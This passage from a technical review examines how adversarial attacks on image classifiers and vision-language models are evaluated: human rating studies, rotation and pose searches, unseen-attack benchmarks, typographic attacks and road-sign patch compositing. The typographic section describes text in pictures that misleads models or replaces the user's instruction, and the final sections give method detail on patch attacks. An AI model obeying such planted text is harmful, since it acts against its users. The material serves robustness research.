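Fazlija and colleagues recruited raters online and required them to read five colour-blindness plates correctly and pick out the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. Those who passed rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs, mixed with six attention checks, and were excluded if they failed two of the checks. Of 128 people invited to the first experiment, 74 provided usable data.

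Fazlija's team used an equivalence test because failing to find a difference with an ordinary significance test may only mean that there were too few raters. The equivalence test starts from the assumption that the two average ratings differ by more than 0.2 points, and an attack counts as imperceptible only if the data rule out a gap that large in either direction. The team chose the 0.2-point threshold based on how much the average rating of real photographs varied in their first three experiments.

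The full study collected about 34,600 ratings from 346 people. It covered three attacks that change colours and three that rework the picture with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. All six failed the test by a wide margin. The gap between real and altered images ranged from 1.1 points for AdvPP, a diffusion attack, to 2.7 points for Natural Color Fool, which recolours regions of the picture.

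Unlike drivers, these raters knew that some pictures were modified and were looking for them. The result refutes claims that the changes are imperceptible, but it is weak evidence that anyone would notice them at the roadside.

The study provides no evidence about labels. The raters judged whether a picture was real but never said what it showed, so the study did not test the first condition of its own definition. This matters most for ACA, another of the diffusion attacks. Fazlija and colleagues describe its output as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, usually with the main object drawn in an abstract way. If some of those images no longer show the labelled object, the classifier was right to change its answer.

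Automated measures of image quality did not substitute for human judgments. When Fazlija's team combined eight such measures into one ranking, the Natural Color Fool attack came first for image quality, although people had found it the easiest to spot.

### Natural-looking and unsuspicious

Researchers often claim that their physical attacks look natural without testing the claim. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, surveyed 48 physical attacks and found 20 papers that stressed how natural or stealthy their attack was, 11 of which reported no experiment to support this.

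Li's team then asked 126 people to rate the naturalness of 2,688 simulated pictures of vehicles on a five-point scale. Unaltered vehicles averaged 3.93, and the most natural of five attacks averaged 2.77. Changing the distance, angle or light raised ratings by up to 35 per cent. One attack was rated more natural than another overall but less natural from ten metres away, so a score from a single photograph is a poor guide to how natural an attack looks in other views.

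People may not suspect an attack even when an object looks unnatural. In *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) showed 100 American car owners clean and attacked versions of a stop sign and a road surface. The participants were less sure that the attacked versions showed a stop sign or clear lane lines. Each then watched a simulated drive in which the car either overshot the altered sign or swerved into a truck after crossing a dirty-looking patch. They did not attribute either failure to an attack, and the researchers suggest that drivers mistook the patch for something familiar, such as ice or a wet road.

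An attacker wants this combination of a visible change and an innocent explanation. But the participants were ordinary drivers answering a survey. A road inspector, or an engineer reading the car's logs after a crash, might well be more suspicious.

### Small changes that alter people's answers

The norm of a change is not a reliable guide to whether the right label has changed. The sticker from the earlier sections has a large L2 size of 43 but leaves the right label unchanged, and an experiment on human vision suggests that even a small change can put the label at risk.

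Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs of 224 by 224 pixels within L2 budgets of mostly 30 or less. The greatest possible L2 distance between two images of this size is about 388, and two ordinary ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The team recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the viewer then chose among nine categories, such as dog, frog and crab.

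At a budget of 30, the outcome depended on how the researchers had chosen the change:

- Random noise of that size leaves people's answers stable, by the team's own estimate.
- Changes computed to fool an ordinary classifier had almost no effect on people.
- Changes computed to fool an adversarially trained classifier, one trained on attacked images, moved about 90 per cent of people's answers away from the original category.

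The team could also steer people towards a category chosen in advance by using the adversarially trained classifier to guide the changes. People picked that category 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. This is probably because such a classifier relies more on features that people also use, so a change that pushes it towards "dog" tends to add something dog-like to the picture.

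The viewing conditions favoured the effect, because people saw each image for only a fifth of a second and could not answer "none of these". Gaziv and colleagues found little difference between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, but an evaluator who wants to know what a sign shows can let people look for as long as a driver would.

The wording of the question matters too. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, people had to choose between the true class and the attacker's class after a brief glimpse. They chose the attacker's class more often than when the researchers had flipped the added pattern upside down. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people guessed which digit a machine had assigned to a distorted numeral, and their guesses tended to match the machine's error. Neither result means that people would have misread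 the picture if asked what it was. A study of label preservation should ask people what the picture is and allow them to answer "I can't tell".

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), comes closer to what an evaluator needs because it applies human labels to a standard benchmark. The team attacked 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with a budget of 8/255, and their best model classified 7,371 correctly. Three people then classified the 2,629 pictures the model got wrong, and were right about 64 per cent of the time on average. If people would classify all the other pictures correctly, human accuracy on the full set is 90.46 per cent. The team treats this as a rough ceiling for models, since a model shouldn't be expected to give a picture its original label when people no longer do.

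Of the 2,629 pictures, 727 were judged invalid because the original label no longer fitted. In 39 per cent of these, the model and most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer. Excluding all 727 raises the model's score from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent.

The ceiling is a rough estimate. All three raters belonged to the research team, and the reported averages imply that they mislabelled more than a tenth of the same pictures before any attack. The corrected score is also biased, because Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid pictures only among the model's failures. Some of the 7,371 successes may also show something new, in which case the model kept an outdated label (the excessive invariance of the previous section) and was wrongly scored as correct. A fair correction would have people label a sample of both the failures and the successes.

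These counts also sit awkwardly with the picture drawn by Addepalli and colleagues. They call a person an oracle and divide the images within a budget into two sets:

OI(x) = {x̂ : O(x̂) = O(x)}  and  OS(x) = {x̂ : O(x̂) ≠ O(x)}

Images in the oracle-invariant set (OI) keep their human label, while those in the oracle-sensitive set (OS) do not. On CIFAR-10, Addepalli's team treats every image within 8/255 as oracle-invariant and places the label changes described earlier at 16/255 and above. They support this with example images, but Bartoldson's team counted label changes and found hundreds at 8/255. Differences between the models may explain part of the disagreement. Bartoldson's models resisted about 74 per cent of attacks at 8/255, compared with about 50 per cent for the standard models that Addepalli's team tested, and attacks on more robust models may have to alter more of what people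 see.

Addepalli and colleagues also found that, at 16/255, attacks that follow the gradients of an adversarially trained model tend to change the human label, while Square, an attack based on random search, tends to preserve it. They therefore used attacks like Square to score models at this larger budget. The choice of attack can matter as much as the budget, so an evaluator who switches to a stronger attack has to check the labels again.

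### How people read altered road signs

The limited direct evidence on stop signs altered with stickers suggests that people still recognize them. In *Drivers’ Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems*, Garcia, Mishler and colleagues showed 205 people recruited through a university an ordinary stop sign and one altered by the method of Eykholt and colleagues. Agreement with "I think this image shows a stop sign" averaged 4.96 out of 5 for the ordinary sign and 4.92 for the altered one. The participants also rated AI's ability to read the altered sign at 4.15, although Eykholt's team had designed the pattern to make a classifier fail.

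*Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs* (Garcia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later extended this to eleven types of sign and 166 licensed drivers. On a seven-point scale, signs with a visible physical attack averaged 6.15 and the originals 6.16. Signs with scrambled pixels averaged 2.54, so participants were not just agreeing with everything. But these averages combine people's ratings of their own ability with their ratings of AI's, so they are an imprecise measure of the human label.

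Both experiments gave participants the answer and asked whether they agreed. Agreeing that a picture shows a stop sign is easier than naming the sign unprompted, and participants could agree that a picture shows a speed-limit sign without reading the number. They also looked at still images for as long as they liked. A driving simulator would add motion and time pressure. *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues) used one to study how drivers take over from an automated car under attack, and a similar set-up could test whether drivers still read the sign correctly.

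Which part of the sign the attacker covers probably matters more than how much. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports two studies of images designed to make a detector report a stop sign where people see none. In the first, 121 people said whether each image contained a real stop sign and whether it was likely to appear in daily life. For one method, 26 per cent took the images for a stop sign, rising to 68 per cent when the images included the word STOP. The images with the word also scored highest for everyday appearance, at 63 per cent, but most people read them as stop signs, so the detector was arguably right to report one. Making an image look more natural can therefore make it less valid as an attack. Even the genuine stop sign scored only 90 per cent, so a study needs unaltered images as a baseline.

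In the second study, the researchers left out one feature at a time and asked 100 people to identify the resulting images. Recognition was lowest without the text, at 19 per cent, compared with 28 per cent without the colour and 35 per cent without the shape. The detector still reported a stop sign in 82 per cent of the images without text. The images were generated, with only three for each missing feature, so the exact order deserves little weight. But the gap between people and the detector matters for the half-covered sign. If mud covers the word, people may no longer call it a stop sign even though the detector still does. A sticker on the red border may cause the detector to miss a sign that people still recognise.

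### Whether a vision-language model can replace the raters

Human ratings are slow and fairly expensive. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of one SCOOTER study at about £215, and of having OpenAI's GPT-4o rate nearly 3,000 images at about $4.90. They gave GPT-4o much the same instructions as the human raters. It correctly judged 96 per cent of real photographs, and between 89 and 95 per cent of the altered ones for four of the six attacks. It correctly judged only 61 per cent for ACA and 29 per cent for AdvPP, which was also the attack that people found hardest to spot.

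That test concerned signs of tampering. The nearest evidence on labels comes from Bartoldson's study, in which GPT-4 classified the same 2,629 pictures as the human raters and got 44 per cent right, about 20 points below their average. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are several generations old by late 2026, so a current model would probably do better. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that a vision-capable AI judge agreed with blind human checks on 99 per cent of 300 items. But that judge was checking whether other models' answers were correct, which is a different task from deciding whether an altered picture has kept its label.

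Even a better AI rater could make the same mistakes as the classifier. Suppose a sticker makes both models label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, while every human driver still sees a stop sign. The evaluator would conclude that the right answer had changed and drop the image from the test. This would raise the classifier's score by excluding an attack that had fooled both models. The risk is realistic because attacks built on one model often transfer to others, and vision-language models are also vulnerable to patches and lighting. People should therefore label every image to which the AI rater and the classifier give the same new label, along with a random sample of the rest.

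## Digital experiments with large changes

In a digital experiment, software alters an image file and the evaluator passes the result to the model, with no printer or camera in between. Software can make the same change to thousands of pictures and try hundreds of changes on each one. Two evaluators who permit the same changes can report very different scores, because one may sample the changes at random while the other searches for those most likely to make the model fail.

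### Rotation and translation

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let software rotate each picture by up to 30 degrees either way and shift it by up to about a tenth of its size in each direction. They kept the range small so that the pictures would still look much the same to a person. A rotation by θ followed by a shift of (δu, δv) moves the pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, to

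u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

The perturbation set has only three parameters, so the team could run several search methods on it and compare them. The simplest applies one random rotation and shift. "Worst of 10" makes ten random draws and keeps the most damaging one. Gradient search takes 200 steps of PGD, adjusting the three parameters instead of the pixels. Grid search tries all 775 combinations of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers with standard training. The MNIST classifier was a small convolutional network, and the classifiers for the other two collections were versions of ResNet, a widely used convolutional network.

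| Search method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random change | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random draw, and on CIFAR-10 they lowered it slightly less. An evaluator who ran only the gradient search would have reported 63 per cent robust accuracy for an ImageNet model whose true robust accuracy is at most 31 per cent.

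Grid search works better than PGD here, whereas in the norm test PGD is the standard tool and a grid is impossible. To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of a few pictures against rotation and shift. The plots have many peaks, most of them low, and a gradient search stops at the nearest one. The MNIST plots also have large flat areas, where the gradient gives no useful direction. In pixel space, by contrast, earlier work had found that searches from different starting points reach peaks of similar height.

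Lost image content was not the main cause of the errors. Rotation pushes the corners of a picture out of the frame, so the team added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and trained new models on the bordered images. Grid search still cut ImageNet accuracy from 73.6 to 15.4 per cent.

Training against small pixel changes gave little or no protection. A CIFAR-10 model trained against L-infinity attacks scored 6.0 per cent under grid search, and the equivalent MNIST model scored 1.2 per cent, far below the ordinary MNIST model's 26.0 per cent. Training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures raised the CIFAR-10 score from 2.8 to 58.9 per cent, but added less than two percentage points on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each picture raised the ImageNet score to 52.8 per cent, but took roughly six times as long as ordinary training.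 Modas warns that training with random rotations of up to 10 degrees may not protect a classifier against larger rotations.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

Rotating a photograph of a bus doesn't show its roof or underside. To test such views, *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) used 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. Six numbers describe an object's pose, three for its rotation and three for its position. The team first rendered 36 ordinary views of each object. Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google, labelled 83 per cent of them correctly, so the graphics were good enough for it to recognise the objects.

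The team then drew poses at random, with every rotation equally likely and the object at any of a wide range of distances. The median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09 per cent. This is an unfair measure of the classifier, because people would probably also fail to recognise the object in some of those views. Alcorn and colleagues themselves describe assigning every possible pose to a class as an ill-posed task. They also started from poses that the classifier got right and varied one pose parameter at a time. For a typical object, a rotation of only 8 to 10 degrees was enough to change the label. This result is more worrying, although many of the starting poses were themselves unusual.

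Gradients were more useful here than in the rotation experiment. The team looked for poses that would produce a chosen wrong label, starting each search from the best of 300 random poses. Random search alone succeeded in 78 per cent of attempts on a typical object and label. Gradients computed directly from a differentiable renderer were too noisy, and searches using them succeeded in only 32 per cent. Gradient descent succeeded in 92 per cent when the software estimated each gradient by nudging the pose and rendering the object again, so gradients can evidently improve a good starting pose even when they are poor at finding one.

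The experiment is also known for its transfer rates. AlexNet, an older classifier, misclassified 99.9 per cent of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence. But AlexNet also misclassified 99.7 per cent of random poses, so choosing poses that had fooled Inception-v3 barely raised its error rate. The result is more informative for YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different collection of photographs. For the 13 objects that YOLOv3 had learned to recognise, it misclassified 75.5 per cent of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3.

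Adding misclassified poses of the 30 objects to AlexNet's training data cut its error rate on those objects from 99.7 to 6.7 per cent. On seven new objects from the same classes, the error rate fell only from 99.8 to 89.2 per cent. AlexNet had mostly learned those 30 objects, and could still misclassify a new bus in an odd pose.

Both experiments mainly tested classifiers from 2012 to 2015, so their error rates should not be applied to current models. Later tests of elastic warping, which bends a picture smoothly as if it were printed on a rubber sheet, give some idea of progress on geometric changes. Kang and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 had 4.4 per cent accuracy under such an attack, while DINOv2, a large model from 2023, had 42.6 per cent.

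### Attacks that the training left out

That comparison comes from the 2023 version of ImageNet-UA, the benchmark of unseen attacks behind the earlier scores for L-infinity training. The first version had six test attacks and this one has nineteen, eight of which form the core test. Every attack has the form

x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where A is a piece of image-editing software and δ is its list of settings. In the Snow attack, for example, δ holds the brightness of each simulated flake. In the Elastic attack it describes how far, and in which direction, each part of the picture moves. The others overlay wood-like rings, coloured polygons or a striped noise pattern, coarsen the pixels in chosen blocks, shift the colour channels in horizontal bars, or alter the picture in the compressed form used by JPEG files. The designers made every A differentiable, so PGD can adjust the settings to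 make the classifier fail.

A norm budget has therefore returned, but it now limits the settings and not the pixels. The same ε can mean a light dusting in one attack and an unreadable picture in another, so the attacks need calibration. The first version did this in four steps, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet:

1. For each attack and strength, train models against that attack and record the best accuracy any of them achieves. Kang and colleagues call this figure ATA, for adversarial training accuracy.
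2. Take as the weakest setting the largest ε at which this accuracy is still close to the accuracy on unaltered pictures.
3. Take as the strongest the smallest ε that pushes it below 25 per cent or produces images that confuse people.
4. Double ε repeatedly between those limits, and keep the six strengths whose ATA values come closest to those of the L-infinity attack.

A model's score against attack A is then

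UAR(A) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ)

where Acc is the model's own accuracy at each of the six strengths. If a model's accuracies add up to 200 and the ATA values to 400, it scores 50. The range of strengths matters because a model trained against L2 changes seemed to resist weak elastic warping and then failed against stronger versions.

The 2023 version uses a simpler score called UA2, the plain average of a model's accuracy under the eight core attacks. The attacks come in three strengths, and the main results use the middle one. Researchers used a human study to check that the pictures keep their meaning at that strength. UA2 scores are not comparable with UAR scores. The table shows UA2 for several models, along with results for three of the eight attacks and an L-infinity test at 4/255. ConvNeXt is a family of modern convolutional networks. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, a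 network that divides a picture into small squares and relates them to one another.

| Model and training | Unaltered | L-infinity test | UA2 | Polygons | Snow | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity (8/255) | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% | 15.6% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, L2 (5) | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% | 15.4% | 39.7% |
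| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity (4/255) | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% | 30.2% | 39.0% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, standard | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2, standard | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 46.2% | 14.2% | 14.3% |

The two ConvNeXt models are 58 points apart on the norm test but only three points apart on UA2. DINOv2 has the highest UA2 in the table although it was not trained against attacks. The norm test and UA2 are correlated across models, as Kang and colleagues point out, but the correlation is too weak for one to replace the other.

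Training against pixel changes improves robustness to some unseen attacks but lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. L2 training at the largest budget raised ResNet-50's UA2 from 1.6 to 13.9 per cent and lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures by 20 points. The gain varied widely by attack, from less than one point against the polygon attack to almost 40 against the JPEG attack.

Kang and colleagues recommend L2 over L-infinity training as a baseline, but the advantage appears only at larger budgets. In the first version of their benchmark, when both kinds of training left about 84 per cent accuracy on unaltered pictures, the average UAR score was 40.0 for L2 and 42.3 for L-infinity. When accuracy was around 75 per cent, L2 scored 50.7 and L-infinity 37.5. The 2023 results follow the same pattern. One probable reason is that a large L2 budget lets the training attack make strong changes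 in a few places. Such changes resemble polygons or snowflakes more closely than faint changes across the whole picture do. Extra data may remove the difference. On CIFAR-10, with about a thousand times as many pictures, nearly all from an image generator, the UA2 scores were 51.2 per cent for L2 and 51.5 per cent for L-infinity.

UA2 is also lenient, because it takes the worst case within each attack but then averages over the eight attacks. An attacker who can choose among them would pick the most damaging one for each picture, so the model's accuracy could be no higher than its lowest score on any single attack. That limit is 14.2 per cent for DINOv2, about half its UA2, and 2.5 per cent for the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base.

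### Training on several kinds of change

An obvious response is joint training, in which the software alters each training picture with two kinds of attack and updates the model on whichever version gives the higher loss. Kang and colleagues tried this with L-infinity and L2 attacks. It took twice the computing time of L2 training alone and raised the best average UAR from 50.7 to 50.9. Combining L-infinity with elastic warping did worse. None of the jointly trained models resisted warping as well as a model trained on moderate warping alone.

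Combining adversarial training with ordinary data augmentation has worked better. On CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues combined L-infinity training at 4/255 with PixMix, which blends training pictures with complex patterns such as fractals. UA2 rose from 37.3 to 45.1 per cent, and accuracy on unaltered pictures from 89.3 to 91.4 per cent. PixMix alone reached a UA2 of only 15.0 per cent.

They report a larger gain for a method that learns which noise to add in order to resist several norm attacks at once. It scored 51.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 21.4 per cent for what they call the best norm-trained baseline. But elsewhere in the paper, plain L2 training scored 45.8 per cent on the same benchmark with the same type of network. If the two results are comparable, the true gain is about five points.

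Some methods improve robustness without adversarial training. AugMix, which combines random edits of each training picture, raised ResNet-50's average UAR from 13.2 to 23.2 in the first version of the benchmark. Training a larger network on about a billion extra images raised that network's UAR by less, from 13.4 to 19.0. Neither method reduced ordinary accuracy by much, if at all, so both are reasonable starting points for a developer who cannot predict the attack.

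### Colour, weather and texture

A coloured lamp or a tinted film shifts the colour of a whole scene. Hu and Shi (2022), in *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, imitated this by laying 27 semi-transparent colours, made from every combination of three levels of red, green and blue, over each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 85.8 per cent to 81.9 under mid-grey, 51.7 under pure green and 49.3 under magenta. The starting accuracy is about ten points higher than usual for this network, so some of the pictures may have come from its training data.

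Averaging over the colours would hide most of the problem. Over all 27 colours, ResNet-50 averages 68.5 per cent and GoogLeNet, an older network, 69.4 per cent, so an evaluator who saw only the averages would call them equally robust. But GoogLeNet scores 64.0 per cent under its worst colour, almost 15 points more than ResNet-50 under magenta. These figures also understate what an attacker could do, because Hu and Shi applied each colour to every picture, and choosing the worst colour for each picture separately could only lower the scores.

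A little arithmetic shows how far average and worst-case accuracy can diverge. Suppose that a fraction q of the permitted changes cause an error on a given picture. A single random test finds an error with probability q, and k independent tests find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Worst-case accuracy counts a picture as a failure if any tested change fools the model. If exactly one of the 775 rotations and shifts in Engstrom's grid fooled the model on every picture, its average accuracy would be 99.9 per cent and its worst-case accuracy zero. Testing ten of the 775 at random on each picture would find the error on only about one picture in 78.

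Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on randomly rotated and shifted pictures. It scored 90.9 per cent under random changes, slightly above its 90.0 per cent on unaltered pictures, but grid search over the same range reduced its accuracy to 58.9 per cent. Random testing alone would have missed this weakness.

The same gap appears with simulated weather. In Kang and colleagues' first version, random snow and fog had little effect on the classifiers, while optimised snow and fog caused high-confidence errors. Fainter flakes in optimised positions did more harm than heavier snow placed at random, so making a random test more severe is a poor substitute for optimisation. In the 2023 version, a model's accuracy under the unoptimised attacks correlated with its score on ImageNet-C, a popular benchmark of random blur, noise and weather effects. Under the optimised attacks, the pattern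 of results looked more like that of a norm test.

Average accuracy is the right measure of accidents, provided that the random changes resemble the weather and lighting a camera will meet. Worst-case accuracy suits an attacker who controls every setting. Most physical attackers control some settings and leave the rest to chance. Someone who shines a coloured lamp on a sign chooses the colour, but not the distance or speed of the next car. The relevant figure for that attacker is

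min over a of E over w of accuracy(a, w)

where a stands for the attacker's choices and w for the conditions outside the attacker's control. It lies between the other two measures, and expectation over transformation is a method of searching for it.

A vehicle wrap changes a vehicle's surface pattern but keeps its shape, so it matters how much a classifier relies on texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by putting an elephant's skin texture on a cat's shape. People mostly answered "cat", while convolutional networks tended to answer "elephant". The researchers controlled the shape and texture of each picture, so the result shows that texture caused the networks' answers.

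In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) looked for the same effect in unaltered photographs. Accuracy differed by up to 66 per cent between photographs with the usual texture for their class and those with another texture. More than 90 per cent of "natural adversarial examples", ordinary photographs that classifiers confidently misclassify, had an unusual texture for their class.

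These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because Hoak and colleagues identified a photograph's texture by comparing the classifier's output on it with its usual output on pure textures. If the classifier mistakes a photograph of an insect for a honeycomb, the method will tend to find a honeycomb-like texture in it, whether or not the texture caused the mistake. Ten students who chose among four textures agreed with the method 61 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, so its results do partly match the textures people see. But the method cannot separate cause from effect as clearly as the experiment with altered cats.

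### Misleading text

Vision-language models have brought in an attack that needs no optimisation at all. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures and their captions to turn both into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a matching caption get similar lists. To classify a picture, the software compares its list v with the list wₖ for each candidate label and returns the label with the highest cosine similarity:

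cos(v, wₖ) = (v · wₖ) / (‖v‖ ‖wₖ‖)

Writing in the picture also affects v. In 2021, Goh and colleagues showed that a misleading written label could override the object it was attached to. Researchers call this a typographic attack. Many chat models that accept images now also use CLIP or one of its relatives as their image encoder, the part that processes pictures.

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test with real handwriting. Nine people took 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as "taxi" beside a clock. The team also made two edited versions of each photograph, one with the writing covered in the note's colour and one with the same word in a computer font. Because the blank note stays in the picture, the drop in accuracy when a word is added directly measures attack gain.

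Each model had to choose between the object and the written word, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Across 99 CLIP-like models, handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The table lists some of these models, followed by chat models.

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 (Google) | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
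| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 87.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

OpenAI's CLIP model chose the written word about two thirds of the time. Both LLaVA models use the same encoder, yet the larger one was right 85 per cent of the time. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a stronger language model can compensate for a weak encoder. But when they gave a LLaVA model an encoder that had done better on their test, its robustness did not clearly improve and its general performance fell.

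The number of parameters made no visible difference among the CLIP-like models, but the training data did. One vision transformer design scored from 68 to 92 per cent with handwriting, depending on which image collection it was trained on. Larger notes also reduced accuracy more, so a result at one distance may not hold at another.

These chat models have all since been superseded, and the strongest had already lost most of the weakness on this task. The result still matters for small models, which developers are more likely to put into cameras and robots. The forced choice is also a narrow test. Naming the attack word in the question may draw the model towards it, and a model that answers freely might mention both the clock and the note.

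The typed versions allow a rare check on whether a digital attack predicts a physical one. Among the CLIP-like models with good accuracy on blank notes, the typed word succeeded on 95 per cent of the photographs where handwriting succeeded. It also succeeded on many where handwriting failed, and lowered average accuracy by 36 points, compared with 26 for handwriting. For the chat models, the two attacks were about equally strong overall but often succeeded on different photographs. The typed word succeeded on only 62 per cent of the photographs where handwriting did. Typed text therefore gives a fair estimate of a chat model's overall score but does not reliably predict whether a particular note will mislead it.

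Work in 2026 has moved towards systems that act on the encoder's output. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies typographic attacks on household robots that handle objects, where a sticker with the wrong word could lead a robot to pick up the wrong item. The paper also describes SceneTAP, which uses a language model to choose the wording and placement of text to suit the scene. SceneTAP misled vision-language models even in physical settings.

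*QuISE* (2026) describes attacks in which text in a picture acts as an instruction that replaces the task the user gave the model. A test that only counts wrong labels would miss these attacks.

Defences have improved too. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) locates the parts of a CLIP encoder that respond to written words and intervenes on them, without further training. This substantially improved the accuracy of several chat models in answering questions about pictures with misleading text.

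### From an altered file to an altered scene

Digital experiments are especially useful because the evaluator can change one thing and hold everything else constant. Two photographs of a physical road sign, one with a sticker and one without, will also differ in light and camera position. The blank notes in SCAM and the black borders in the rotation experiment each rule out an alternative explanation, which is hard to do outdoors.

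Large samples also make small differences easier to detect. The 95 per cent margin of error on an accuracy score is at most about 0.4 percentage points with 50,000 images and about 3 with 1,162. But the number of images can overstate the amount of evidence. Alcorn and colleagues rendered many poses of only 30 objects, and the failure on seven new objects shows that a result for one fire truck may be a poor guide to results for another.

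This design does not test whether anyone could produce the change in front of a camera. Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning*, point out that a physical attacker has fewer possible changes to choose from than someone who can edit the file. The perturbation sets above differ greatly in how practical they are. Anyone can write on a sticky note or turn a sign by 20 degrees, but tinting a whole scene magenta takes a filter on the lens or a strong lamp at night. Nobody can set the brightness of each snowflake, so a successful Snow attack proves that a damaging image exists, but not that an attacker could create it physically or how often real snow would produce it.

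A classifier's physical failure rate can be higher or lower than its digital one. Printing and photographing a pattern may weaken it, but a real object can also change the image in ways that the digital tests did not include, for example by casting a shadow or reflecting the sun.

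## Tests in composited, simulated and reconstructed scenes

Few evaluators can afford to test a patch on real streets by printing it and photographing it in thousands of places, but they can approximate those streets on a computer in three ways. Compositing draws a patch into existing photographs. Simulation builds the whole scene, including the patch, in a game engine. Reconstruction turns photographs of one real place into a 3D model and attaches the patch to an object in it. Each method keeps some features of the real world and drops others, which limits how far its success rates apply to real streets.

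### Fitting a patch to a real road sign

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *REAP*, took 8,433 street photographs from a public collection and worked out how a sticker would look on each of the 14,651 road signs in them. The collection supplies the outline of every sign, and the software uses it in four steps:

1. It fills in dents in the outline, which come from labelling errors or from objects in front of the sign.
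2. It fits an ellipse. If the ellipse fits badly, the sign is not round, and the software fits a polygon instead.
3. It compares the shape with the type of sign that a separate classifier reports, and flags any mismatch for a person to check.
4. It picks four keypoints, which are corners of the polygon or the ends of the ellipse's long and short axes.

Matching these keypoints to the same four points on a flat drawing of the sign gives a perspective transform, which tilts and shrinks the patch to match the sign. Triangular signs have only three corners, so they get a simpler transform without perspective. The team then checked all the annotations by eye.

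The patch also has to match the light, so the software changes each of its pixel values P, on a scale from 0 to 1, to

P_relit = αP + β

where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. β is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the photographed sign, and α is the distance from there to the 80th percentile. If those percentiles are 0.15 and 0.45 on a shaded sign, then β is 0.15 and α is 0.30. Black areas of the patch become 0.15 and white areas 0.45, so the patch loses 70 per cent of its contrast.

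To check the method, the team photographed 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, and rendered the same patch onto the clean photographs. In these 44 pairs, the perspective transform placed the patch's corners with about a third less error than shifting and resizing did. The typical error in pixel values was 0.11, or 28 steps out of 255. That exceeds the usual norm budgets, so REAP suits bold patches better than faint patterns. The check compared only how the pictures looked, and did not test whether a detector misses the same signs in the photographs as in the renderings.

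### Success rates on real and drawn signs

Hingun and colleagues attacked three detectors: Faster R-CNN, an older design that proposes regions and then classifies them; YOLOF, which does both in one pass; and DINO, a transformer unrelated to the DINOv2 model in the previous section. With full access to each detector, they optimised one patch per type of sign and used it on all other signs of that type. They counted an attack as successful if the detector found the sign without the patch but missed or mislabelled it with the patch.

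The table shows success rates on REAP-S, a version that groups the signs into 11 shapes and sizes. For comparison, the table includes a simpler test, like those in many earlier papers, in which software pastes a drawing of a patched sign onto a random background. "Trained" marks detectors with adversarial training. Ten inches is about 25 centimetres.

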